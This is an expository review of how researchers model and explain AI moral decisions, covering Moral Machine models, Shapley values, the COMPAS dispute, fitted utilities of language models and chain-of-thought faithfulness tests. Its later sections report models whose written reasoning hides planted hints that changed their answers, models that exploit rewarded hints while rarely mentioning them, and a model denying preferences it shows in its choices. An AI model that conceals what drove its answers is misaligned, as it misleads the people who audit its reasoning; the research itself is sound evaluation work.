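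Agrawal and colleagues describe the final model as entirely interpretable and print all of its roughly 210 weights, many of which overlap. The utilities of a man (0.339) and a dog (0.333) are almost equal, but a separate rule for humans against animals has a weight of 1.034. Leaving out the signal and the car's course, that rule raises the man's chance of being saved from about 50% to 74%. The model from the automatic search, fitted to the same kind of data without that rule, gives the man a utility of 0.692 and the dog 0.152. A weight in such a model therefore means little without the other weights, as with correlated features in a linear model. A patient reader can still work out exactly how the model reached any decision, which isn't possible with the neural network.

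*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* later applied the method outside ethics. It used a large model called Centaur in place of the network to refine a readable model of how people choose between options with several attributes. The refined model predicted those choices as well as Centaur did.

### Inside a two-layer transformer

Goel and colleagues kept the neural network as the final product and made it small. Each of the 46 tokens in their transformer describes one character type on one side of the dilemma. A token is a vector of 64 numbers, with 32 for the type of character, 16 for how many there are and 16 for the side they are on. A side with no doctors still has a doctor token, with a count of zero. This layout builds in the researchers' hypothesis that a moral choice depends on who is affected, how many they are and which group they belong to. The experiments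 could show how the network combines these facts, but not whether people think in those terms.

The model correctly predicted 77.1% of choices in scenarios that Goel and colleagues had kept out of training. A version with three layers and four heads per layer reached 77.5%, but they judged the 0.4-point gain too small to justify the extra complexity. The figures are close to those of Agrawal and colleagues, but the two teams used different parts of the Moral Machine data, so the difference between their results is not very meaningful.

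A sensible model should give the same verdict when the two groups trade places. This one didn't do so reliably, so the researchers run every dilemma twice and average the results:

P(save group 1) = ½ [σ(f(group 0, group 1)) + 1 − σ(f(group 1, group 0))]

Here f is the network's output and σ converts it to a probability. Suppose the network gives group 1 a 70% chance in the first order, and gives group 0 a 40% chance after the swap, which leaves 60% for group 1. The reported answer is the average, 65%. Averaging makes the answer independent of the order, but the network itself is still biased towards one side. An experiment on a single pass through the network therefore examines something slightly different from the procedure that makes the decision.

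The researchers estimated the effect of each character type by generating 20,000 artificial scenarios and measuring how the probability of saving a group changed when that character was in it, holding the sizes of both groups constant. A pregnant woman raised the probability by 0.12, a baby in a stroller by 0.11, a girl by 0.09 and a boy by 0.08. A criminal lowered it by 0.10, an old woman by 0.06, a cat by 0.05 and a homeless person by 0.04. Ordinary men and women had almost no effect.

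The numbers in this list are averages over many mixed groups. An old woman ranks slightly below a cat, but we can't infer from this what the model would do with an old woman on one side and a cat on the other. Agrawal and colleagues found that people apply a special preference for humans in that kind of dilemma. If the transformer learned the same preference, averaging over random groups would mostly hide it.

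Goel and colleagues next examined where in the network various biases arise. For each attention head, they multiplied how much the head's attention varied between scenarios by how strongly it correlated with the model's preference for the favoured group. By this measure, bias against criminals is almost entirely in the first layer (0.013, with a negligible amount in the second), while the preference for humans over animals is mainly in the second. Biases about age and social role are spread across both. The researchers infer that the first layer picks out individual traits and the second compares the groups, and they propose correcting the bias against criminals by adjusting one head in the first layer.

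That proposal needs better evidence. A head's attention can correlate with a decision without contributing to it, for instance because both respond to the presence of a criminal. Attention weights also show where a head gets information, but not how it uses it. Switching the head off and checking whether the bias disappears would test the claim, as would the patching and steering methods that others have used on large language models. The paper reports no such test for the heads.

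Goel and colleagues used circuit probing, a method that Lepori and colleagues introduced in 2024 to find a small group of neurons that carries a particular quantity. Goel and colleagues first derived a moral weight for each character type by having the model compare characters in pairs, with a man set at 1. They added up the weights on each side of real dilemmas and labelled each dilemma by the side with the higher total. Then they trained a mask over the 256 neurons in the second layer to keep as few neurons as possible while still separating the two labels. The mask kept 45 neurons, from which a simple classifier could read the label with 95.1% accuracy.

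When the researchers switched the 45 neurons off, the model's agreement with the labels fell from 92.1% to 90.8%, a drop of 1.2 points before rounding. Always guessing the more common side would have matched 77.7% of the labels, so the full model was 14.4 points above that baseline, and the circuit accounted for about 8% of the margin. Removing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect, so the 45 neurons do contribute something, but the same information probably also reaches the output by other routes through the residual stream. A classifier's ability to read a quantity from some neurons is weak evidence of how much the decision depends on them.

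The labels come from the model's own weights, not from human choices, so the circuit helps compute the model's scores whether or not people agree with them. Adding up one fixed weight per character reproduces 92.1% of the transformer's decisions. A table of 23 numbers could therefore capture much of what the network does, and it would be close to the choice model that Agrawal and colleagues started with.

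Goel and colleagues also tried to explain single decisions by scoring each token's relevance. In a choice between three men and three criminals, the criminal token scored 0.27, as one would expect. Female and male doctors scored 0.03 each, although the scenario contained no doctors, and the men scored 0.01. The absence of doctors is an input to this network and might have had some influence, but the scores don't explain why it would matter more than the presence of the men.

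### How people decide who gets a kidney

A model that predicts three out of four human choices may still reach them differently than people do. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* by interviewing 20 members of the American public about kidney transplants. Participants imagined being on a hospital committee that writes the allocation rules. They discussed which facts about a patient should count, then chose between pairs of patients and explained their choices. The patients differed in expected years of life gained, number of dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, time on the waiting list and serious crimes. The two pairs that everyone saw were deliberately hard, and participants split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

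Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed the facts before weighing them. One considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, reasoning that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. A linear model with a weight on the number of dependents cannot represent this, because it adds as much for the second child as for the first. Some participants gave weight to waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Others ignored small differences, or counted dependents only if the patient was young, so the importance of one fact depended on another. For hard cases, some relied on a single decisive feature and others added up points.

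When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, most participants chose the weighted sum as the closest to their own, though they couldn't give precise weights. Their reasoning about actual patients often didn't fit that description. During the interview, four participants changed their minds about what mattered. One had ruled out working hours but then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life.

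Keswani and colleagues conclude that a model can be fully readable and still not decide as people do. Their evidence is strongest against models that take a weighted sum of raw facts. A readable model can easily replace "number of dependents" with "has dependents", and the rule favouring humans over animals on the Moral Machine is a similar addition.

Differences between people are harder to deal with. Suppose ten committee members each give priority to any patient who has waited long enough, but the first member's cutoff is one year, the second's is two, and so on up to ten. The share of members who would give a patient priority then rises by a tenth with each year of waiting. A model that gives every year the same weight predicts this share perfectly, but it explains only the overall pattern of votes and not any single vote, because each member applies a cutoff. Models of the Moral Machine,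 which pool millions of people's choices, could contain many averages of this kind.

A hospital that used such a model to rank patients could still explain its rankings exactly. It could tell the patient who came second that she did not get the kidney because she had waited three fewer years. This would be the true reason for the model's decision, although none of the ten people thought about waiting that way.

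The reasons people gave in the interviews may not be their real ones. If Haidt is right that reasons often come after the judgement, some participants may have described a procedure they never followed. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not detect considerations that participants left out. With only three choices per person, they also couldn't test whether the rules people described would predict their later choices.

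### Whether a machine should reason like its users

Much of the same group later argued that developers should try to close the gap. In *Position*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call for AI that reasons as its user would with enough time and information, and that reports this reasoning truthfully. They argue that some people will refuse to let any other kind of AI decide for them when the stakes are high, and that researchers should be able to build it, though they don't claim that such a system is always best. They cite work by Chanda and colleagues in which dermatologists trusted a melanoma program more when its explanations overlapped more with their own.

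Their new evidence is a survey of 150 Americans, who chose between three imaginary systems of equal accuracy. One hid its reasoning, one reported reasoning unlike a human's, and one reported reasoning like a human's. A clear majority preferred the last in 5 of 16 areas, including moral dilemmas, medical allocation, bail and military targeting. But the descriptions favored that system. It reasoned as "a thoughtful, informed person" would, while the reasoning of the system unlike a human could feel "unfamiliar or foreign", so respondents may have preferred the human-like system because it sounded thoughtful. Because the survey assumed equal accuracy, it also cannot show how much accuracy people would give up for a system that reasons as they do.

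One objection is that a system's record matters more than its method. A patient may care less about whether the allocation program resembles her doctor than about whether it gives kidneys to people who will benefit. Keswani and colleagues agree that accuracy is among the first considerations but maintain that it doesn't settle the matter for everyone. A second objection is that human-like models will predict worse. Keswani and colleagues see no reason in principle why this should be so, and they reply that early attempts haven't always lost accuracy. The revised choice model for the Moral Machine partly supports them, since it matched a neural network, though its task was simple and had a fixed list of characters. A third objection is that nobody can collect enough data to model one person. They suggest starting with narrow tasks and asking people for their reasons as well as their choices.

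It is also unclear which human reasoning a machine should copy. A model that mirrored Moral Machine visitors would protect criminals less than other humans. Keswani and colleagues want the system to follow reasoning that its user endorses, which may differ from the reasoning behind the user's past choices. They give the example of a hiring manager who says she values a mix of educational backgrounds but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities. They would show her the conflict and ask whether to change the model or her decisions. Changing the model would make it worse at predicting her past choices but closer to how she wants to choose.

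## Explaining a decision from outside the model

Courts and hospitals often buy scoring software whose formula the vendor keeps secret, and most companies that sell access to language models do not publish the models' parameters. An outsider can still submit cases and record the answers. Mumuni and Mumuni call an explanation method model-agnostic if it works on any model without examining its internals.

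### Dividing a score among the facts

In an invented example, a program advises a parole board by giving each prisoner a risk score from 0 to 100, and recommends refusing parole at 60 or above. A prisoner under 25 with many convictions and no job offer scores 80. An older prisoner with few convictions and a job offer scores 30. To find out what accounts for the 50-point difference, an investigator changes these three facts about the older prisoner in every possible combination and submits each version to the program.

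| Facts changed | Score | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | Release |
| Convictions | 40 | Release |
| Age | 40 | Release |
| Job | 30 | Release |
| Convictions and age | 70 | Refuse |
| Convictions and job | 50 | Release |
| Age and job | 40 | Release |
| All three | 80 | Refuse |

The convictions add 10 points for an older man with a job and 40 for a young man without one, so their share of the total is not obvious. The usual solution is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the members of a group. It adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes:

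φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of fact i, n is the number of facts, and v is the program's score. The sum covers every set S of facts that leaves out i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of facts in it. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i. With three facts, it is 1/3 when S contains none or both of the others and 1/6 when it contains one:

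convictions = ⅓(40 − 30) + ⅙(70 − 40) + ⅙(50 − 30) + ⅓(80 − 40) = 25

The same calculation gives 20 points to age and 5 to the missing job offer, bringing the total to 50. The shares always add up to the difference being explained, and a fact that never changes the score gets zero.

Three facts require eight queries, but twenty would require more than a million, so software normally estimates the shares from a sample of orders. Some combinations may also describe impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with twenty years of convictions, and the program's response to them is weak evidence of how it treats real prisoners.

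The result also depends on who the prisoner is compared with. If the other prisoner is also under 25, age gets no points, the convictions get 35 and the job offer still gets 5. Both calculations are correct, but only the comparison with an older man can show that the program counts youth against a prisoner.

### The smallest change that flips the decision

A prisoner may care less about shares of a score than about what would have got him released. A counterfactual explanation answers this by finding the most similar case that gets a different decision:

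minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the actual case, x′ is the altered one, f is the decision and d measures how far apart the cases are. In the parole example, a job offer would lower the score only to 70, so the program would still advise refusal. Being over 25 would lower it to 50 and having few convictions would lower it to 40, and either would change the advice. Which change is smaller depends on how d weights years against convictions, and someone has to choose that weighting. The prisoner can't undo his convictions and can only wait to get older, so he can learn from the explanation why he stays in prison but can do little to change the outcome.

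With a language model, the investigator edits the text. In the question about the doctor, she might replace "he means to hurt his former partner" with "he sometimes imagines hurting his former partner" and find that the answer changes from yes to no. The edit makes the threat less likely, but it also removes the intention, and either could explain the new answer. Testing several rewrites that change only one of the two would help separate their effects.

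### The recidivism dispute

COMPAS, a commercial program used in American courts, estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, kept the formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, the program had rated about 45% of Black defendants and about 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

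Both claims can be true at once. Imagine two groups of 100 people, where 50 people in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk and will reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Rated high risk but will not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Share of high-risk people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high risk | 40% | 10% |

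A high-risk rating means the same thing in both groups, and the program gives that rating to 60% of reoffenders in each. Yet people in group A who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be rated high-risk as those in the other group who will not. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, proved that an imperfect score generally cannot equalise all these rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. Choosing which rate to equalise is a moral decision that more data cannot settle.

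ProPublica also tried to explain the scores by fitting a statistical model to them. Its reporters concluded that Black defendants received higher scores than white defendants of similar age and criminal history. Cynthia Rudin objected that this was a model of COMPAS and not COMPAS itself. In later work, she and her colleagues argued that the reporters had assumed too simple a relationship between age and the score. Since the Black defendants were younger on average, part of the effect of age could look like an effect of race. With a more flexible treatment of age, Rudin's group found little evidence that COMPAS depended on race beyond its links with age and criminal history. Her objection does not affect the difference in false alarms, which ProPublica counted directly.

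A vendor might defend such a difference as necessary for accuracy. Vijayaraghavan and Badea cite work by Coston and colleagues, who calculated how much the disparities between groups could vary among all the models that perform about equally well on a task. One of the tasks was predicting reoffending. If the range is wide, the vendor could have chosen a fairer model with little loss of accuracy.

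### Fidelity, stability and consistency

Disputes like the one over COMPAS show that the explanations themselves need to be graded. Vijayaraghavan and Badea list three measures from work by Dai and colleagues: fidelity, stability and consistency.

Fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces the model's outputs. Suppose someone summarises the parole program as "it refuses prisoners with many convictions". This matches the advice in six of the eight rows of the table, so its fidelity is 75% if every row counts equally. It is right in all four rows for prisoners under 25 but in only two of the four for older prisoners, so it is useless to them. This is a fairness problem in its own right, and a single average would hide it.

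Stability is the degree to which similar cases get similar explanations. Two prisoners who differ by a week in age should normally hear the same reasons. But if the program treats people differently once they turn 25, an accurate explanation has to change at that age too, so perfect stability is not always desirable.

An explanation method is consistent if running it twice on the same case gives the same result. Sampling can make a method inconsistent. In the parole example, an estimate based on one random order could give the convictions anything from 10 to 40 points, while the average over all six orders is always 25.

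None of these measures amounts to faithfulness, since a summary can match every output and still describe a process that never took place.

### Randomising the scenario

To find out what a model tends to do across many cases, researchers can vary all the attributes at random and measure how much each one shifts the choice on average. This is called conjoint analysis. For age in the Moral Machine dilemmas, the quantity is:

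effect of age = P(spared | young) − P(spared | old)

The other attributes vary at random, so they balance out over enough scenarios. An effect of 0.5 means that a young group survives 75% of the time when it faces an old one.

Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, applied this method to 52 models. They gave each one between 5,000 and 50,000 scenarios and required it to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". They then calculated nine effects per model, a₁ to a₉, and compared them with the human effects, h₁ to h₉, from the original experiment:

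distance = √[ (a₁ − h₁)² + (a₂ − h₂)² + … + (a₉ − h₉)² ]

| Model | Distance from human choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 0.6 |
| Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 (70B) | 0.7–0.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) | about 2.0 |

Commercial models had a median distance from people of 0.9, compared with 1.2 for open models, but open models with more than ten billion parameters also had a median of 0.9. Larger open models tended to be closer to people (the rank correlation between size and distance was −0.54), with many exceptions.

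Newer versions were not reliably closer. Llama 3 with eight billion parameters had a distance of 0.8, and its successor, Llama 3.1, had twice that. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers over pedestrians, with an effect of 0.7, while a later version favoured pedestrians just as strongly. A hospital or carmaker that tests a commercial model this way would have to repeat the test after every update.

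A smaller distance from human preferences does not necessarily make a model's choices morally better. GPT-4o's preference for the young was about 0.2, compared with 0.5 for people, which increases its distance. But Germany's ethics commission wanted no preference by age, so GPT-4o did better than the public by that standard. The measure also does not distinguish preferences that are stronger than people's from those that are weaker. GPT-4 almost always saved humans over animals and larger groups over smaller ones (effects above 0.9, compared with roughly 0.6 for people), which suggests a much more rigid rule than the human average.

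An average effect can also hide how a model uses an attribute. Suppose a model spares the young when everyone is crossing legally and the old when everyone is crossing illegally. If the two situations are equally common, its average age effect is zero, the same as for a model that ignores age. Researchers can find such patterns only if they think to analyse attributes together.

Leaving out refusals can also distort the results. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier study that used the same prompts, excluded answers that did not clearly pick a case. If a model mostly declines to choose when the victims differ in social status, its remaining answers make it look more willing to rank people by status than it is.

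### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

Conjoint analysis needs scenarios made of the same few attributes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead compared 500 very different outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. "Preference" here can mean no more than a regularity in these answers.

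From the answers they estimated a utility for each outcome. In their model, the utility of an outcome x varies from one choice to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x), and the higher value wins:

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model picks the outcome with the higher average about 76% of the time. These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

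To see how models trade lives against each other, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people from each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

"Utility Engineering" calculates that GPT-4o would exchange roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, based on the numbers of lives at which the two curves give equal utility. The paper notes that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

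Such a ratio can come from a weak preference. Suppose a is 0.1 for both countries, so the model barely responds to the number of lives, and b is higher by 0.23 for Japan. The exchange rate is then e^(0.23/0.1), or about ten to one. But with variances of 1, the model would pick one Japanese life over one American life only about 56% of the time. These values are invented, and GPT-4o's real curves may be steeper, but a reader needs the choice probabilities as well as the ratio to judge the strength of a preference.

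### Whether the preferences are real

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the answer format had created the preferences between countries that Mazeika and colleagues had found. They asked GPT-4o to compare the same 11 countries on two answer scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale. In a separate test with survey questions, reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often shifted models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

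Mazeika and colleagues had already found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed similar across seven languages, different phrasings and different option labels, and when the question followed long passages of unrelated code. But they also found that models sometimes picked "A" whichever outcome it stood for, which they interpret as a way of expressing indifference when the format has no option for it. They therefore ask every question in both orders, so that a model that always picks "A" counts as choosing each outcome half the time. Averaging over both orders made the utilities better at predicting choices they had not been fitted to.

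This addresses the problem of option order well, since a habit of saying "A" cannot produce a consistent preference for Japan over the United States. It does not explain why the preference disappears when GPT-4o can choose a neutral answer. The model may have a slight tendency that appears only when it must choose, or its training may have taught it to say "no preference" about nationality regardless of its other tendencies. Whether the test should include a neutral answer depends on how the model will be used, because a program that has to rank patients for a kidney cannot answer "no preference" every time, while an adviser often can.

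Researchers have also tested whether fitted utilities affect anything besides choices. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a harder test. They fitted utilities that predicted seven models' new choices with 94% accuracy, then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Language-model judges who did not see the promise preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better text in 76.8% of comparisons, so the judges could detect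 an improvement. At least for these tasks, the utilities predicted how the models answered questions about outcomes but not what made them work harder.

### Different rules, same choices

A fitted utility also assumes that the choices follow a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this by asking seven open models which of two Moral Machine characters a car should sacrifice. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Across the models, such inconsistencies were too large for a single ranking with random noise to explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same.

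Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose it picks one of these at random for every question, with the character it would sacrifice first on the left:

athlete, executive, old woman
executive, old woman, athlete
old woman, athlete, executive

Two of the three rankings put the athlete before the executive, two put the executive before the old woman, and two put the old woman before the athlete. The model therefore makes each of these choices two-thirds of the time. A model with no rankings, only a separate two-to-one tendency for each pair, would produce the same frequencies.

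Mixtures of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking, especially on the Moral Machine. But the researchers also found mixtures when they asked the models which of two cities had more people, and they attribute the extra rankings there to confusion about particular cities. They acknowledge that nobody has independently confirmed the rankings, and suggest looking for them in the models' activations.

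The problem also affects Shapley values and counterfactuals. Two different programs could have produced the parole advice in the table. One estimates the danger to the public and refuses parole when the estimate reaches 60. The other applies the rule that young men with many convictions deserve to serve their full sentence, and never estimates danger. Both refuse exactly the prisoners who are under 25 and have many convictions, so they give the same advice in all eight cases. They therefore have the same counterfactuals and the same Shapley values for the decision to refuse, which are one half for age, one half for convictions and zero for the job offer.

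If the board could see the scores, it would notice that a job offer sometimes lowers them and could rule out the second program as described. But someone could write a third program that stores all eight scores in a list and looks them up. Vijayaraghavan and Badea raise the same problem with the Moral Turing Test, a proposal by Allen and colleagues to give two systems the same moral status if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs. A machine that had memorised enough acceptable answers would pass, but it might handle a new case badly.

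The first two programs would make different decisions if the facts changed. If new research showed that young men with many convictions rarely reoffend after release, correcting the risk estimates would lead the first program to grant them parole. The second would still refuse them, because its rule does not depend on whether they are dangerous.

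## Testing the reasons a model writes

Unlike the parole program, language models can give reasons with their advice, but those reasons may not show whether a model is estimating danger or handing out punishment. A model may write "he poses a danger to the public" only because sentences like that tend to accompany a refusal of parole. Researchers therefore change something in the question or in the reasoning and check whether the verdict and the text respond as they should.

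### Prompting a model through the purpose of a rule

Researchers first used written reasoning on moral cases to improve a model's verdicts rather than to explain them. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) wanted a model to recognise when people think it is all right to break a rule. Of 86 people they asked, 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar skip the line at a deli, but only 5% would let someone skip a line because his flight leaves in three hours, even though the rule against cutting in line forbids both.

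The test has 148 short cases about three rules. Two are familiar rules against cutting in line and interfering with other people's property, and the third is an invented ban on cannonballing into the pool at a summer camp. In some cases the ban is meant to protect children's art from splashes, and in others it is meant to spare the children in the art tent the noise. A small child who makes a big splash but no sound therefore defeats the ban's purpose only in the first kind of case.

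The method, MoralCoT, asks the model InstructGPT a series of questions and adds each answer to the prompt before asking the next:

what is the rule for?
does this act defeat that purpose?
who gains and who loses if the rule is broken?
taking all this into account, is it OK to break the rule?

The model's answer to the last question is its verdict. Jin and colleagues scored verdicts with F1, a measure that penalises a model for giving the same answer every time. Asking the questions raised InstructGPT's score from 53.9 to 64.5 out of 100, where random guessing gets 49.4. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 64.4% to 66.1%, but the share of errors that came from sticking to the rule when people would allow an exception fell from nearly all to about two-thirds.

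The written steps helped InstructGPT judge exceptions, but a reader who concluded from them that it was judging by the purpose of the rule would probably be wrong. When the researchers graded the intermediate answers, those about purpose had an F1 of 36.6, below the 41.5 of random guessing. Answers about gains and losses were better than chance, so the improvement may have come from those.

The researchers also asked InstructGPT to explain verdicts it had given without the steps. Every explanation supported its verdict, but such agreement is easy to get and proves little about how the model reached the verdict. In 79% of cases, the explanation quoted the rule and left out the new circumstances that made the case unusual. Among the cases about a bathroom line, the similarity of two verdicts correlated at 0.90 with the similarity of the cases' wording, compared with 0.19 across the whole test.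 The model may therefore have been matching words in those cases, even though its explanations were about fairness.

### Hiding a cue in the question

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues introduced a more demanding test. A researcher adds something to the prompt that should not affect the answer, checks that it does, and then reads the model's reasoning to see whether it mentions the addition. In the question about the doctor, the user might add that he sits on a hospital ethics board and thinks the answer is no. The model's answer might then change from yes to no, with three sentences of reasoning about the importance of trust between doctor and patient. Those sentences are reasonable, but they omit the remark about the ethics board, which changed the answer.

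The score counts only the cases in which the cue worked:

faithfulness = answers changed by the cue whose reasoning acknowledges it / all answers changed by the cue

Checking whether a model's written reasoning mentions a planted cue measures one narrow part of faithfulness. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) explains that researchers use a known influence because a model's true internal process may be too complex for anyone to establish. The reasoning could mention the cue and still leave out everything else that affected the answer.

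Turpin and colleagues planted cues in prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, or worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these cues systematically shifted the models' answers and that the written reasoning did not mention them.

The test suits moral dilemmas because it only checks whether the answer changes, so no correct answer is needed. Moral questions also contain their own cues, such as emotional details. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites work by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in scenarios with little ambiguity. A reader of the model's reasoning would want to know whether it mentions the emotional context or gives a more respectable reason.

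### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

The other classic method changes the reasoning instead of the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 100 reasoning texts per question from a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each text off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer at each point. If the model gives its final answer without any reasoning and still gives it after each added sentence, the reasoning did not change the answer.

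In a variant, another model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning to introduce a mistake, and the original model continues from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model originally multiplied the two and got 7.2%. When the other model changed 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, which was not one of the answer choices, and chose 4.67%, so its answer clearly depended on the written reasoning. The equivalent test for the doctor would be to insert "the patient has not named anyone" into the reasoning and see whether the model's answer changes from yes to no.

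The table gives results for four of the eight sets. The first two columns of numbers are roughly the average chance that the answer differed from the original, taken over all the places where the researchers intervened.

| Questions | Reasoning cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28%, 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42%, 43% |
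| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71%, 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96%, 96% |

The model's answers depended on its written reasoning for algebra, but hardly at all for easy science questions. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies on written reasoning when it can't do the task without it. Consistent with this, they found that larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. Moral questions could fall anywhere in this range. A model trained on thousands of discussions of medical confidentiality may already have an answer before it writes any reasoning, as it does with easy science questions.

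In a further experiment, replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of the reasoning doesn't come merely from the extra computation a longer text allows. In another, having a different model paraphrase the reasoning left performance about the same, which is evidence against the model relying on a code hidden in its choice of words.

The reasons a model writes may be true even if cutting them never changes its verdict. The model may have weighed the seriousness of the threat while it processed the question, settled on yes, and then described that weighing accurately. A change in the verdict also doesn't prove that the reasons are complete. In the earlier example of the user from the ethics board, his remark may lead the model to write about trust, and those sentences may then lead it to answer no. Cutting them would change the answer, so the text would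 pass this test even though it never mentions the remark.

### Reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which write long reasoning before they answer and depend on it for much of their ability. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested whether this reasoning is faithful by planting six types of hint in exam questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful reasoning was longer than the faithful reasoning, so greater length did not indicate faithfulness. When training rewarded models for exploiting a hint, they used it more often but mentioned it in their reasoning in fewer than 2% of cases.

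Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models from nine families, using 498 exam questions and the same six types of hint, which include a suggested answer, a visual pattern, information in the file's metadata and information obtained unethically. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each type of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method and family predicted this rate better than its size did.

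How often the reasoning mentioned a hint also depended on the type of hint, with a rate of 53.9% for suggested answers and only 35.5% for hints that worked through consistency. Suggestions from the user are the type most likely to occur in requests for moral advice, because people usually show whose side they are on when they describe a quarrel.

All of these rates depend on the grader. In related work on the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three ways of classifying the texts gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For suggested answers, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. Graders could disagree, for example, about a text that contains "the professor thinks it's A, but let me check" and then settles on A. Comparing a rate from 2025 with one from 2026 is therefore risky unless the same grader produced both.

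By a keyword count, models mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning text and about 28.6% of the time in their final answers. Young infers that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A more ordinary explanation is that final answers are written for the user and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, a patient who reads only the final explanation sees much less than an auditor who reads the reasoning.

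### Moral reasons and moral choices

These tests used exam questions. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models six classic moral dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the case of Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife. They asked each question in three ways: plainly, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. They collected more than 600 responses.

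Other language models then sorted the reasons into the stages of Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. People reason from punishment and self-interest in the lowest stages, from social expectations and then the law (stage 4) in the middle stages, and from abstract principles such as universal rights in the highest stages.

| Kohlberg stage | Model responses | Human adults (approximate) |
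|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4% | 30% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 and 6 | 86% | 20% |

Size and prompting made little difference. Even the smallest model, with eight billion parameters, averaged stage 5.17. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself.

The table supports the part about language. The rest is harder to establish, as the researchers acknowledge, because developers train models towards answers that mention rights and harm, and the same vocabulary counts towards Kohlberg's top stages. They offer a coding model, Qwen3-30B Coder, as a partial check, saying it had less moral training and scored lower. But its average stage was 5.33, higher than that of Qwen3-32B, a general model of about the same size, which had the lowest average of all at 5.00. They also treat it as a bad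 sign that each model stayed at nearly the same stage on every dilemma, but so would a philosopher who weighed everybody's welfare in every case.

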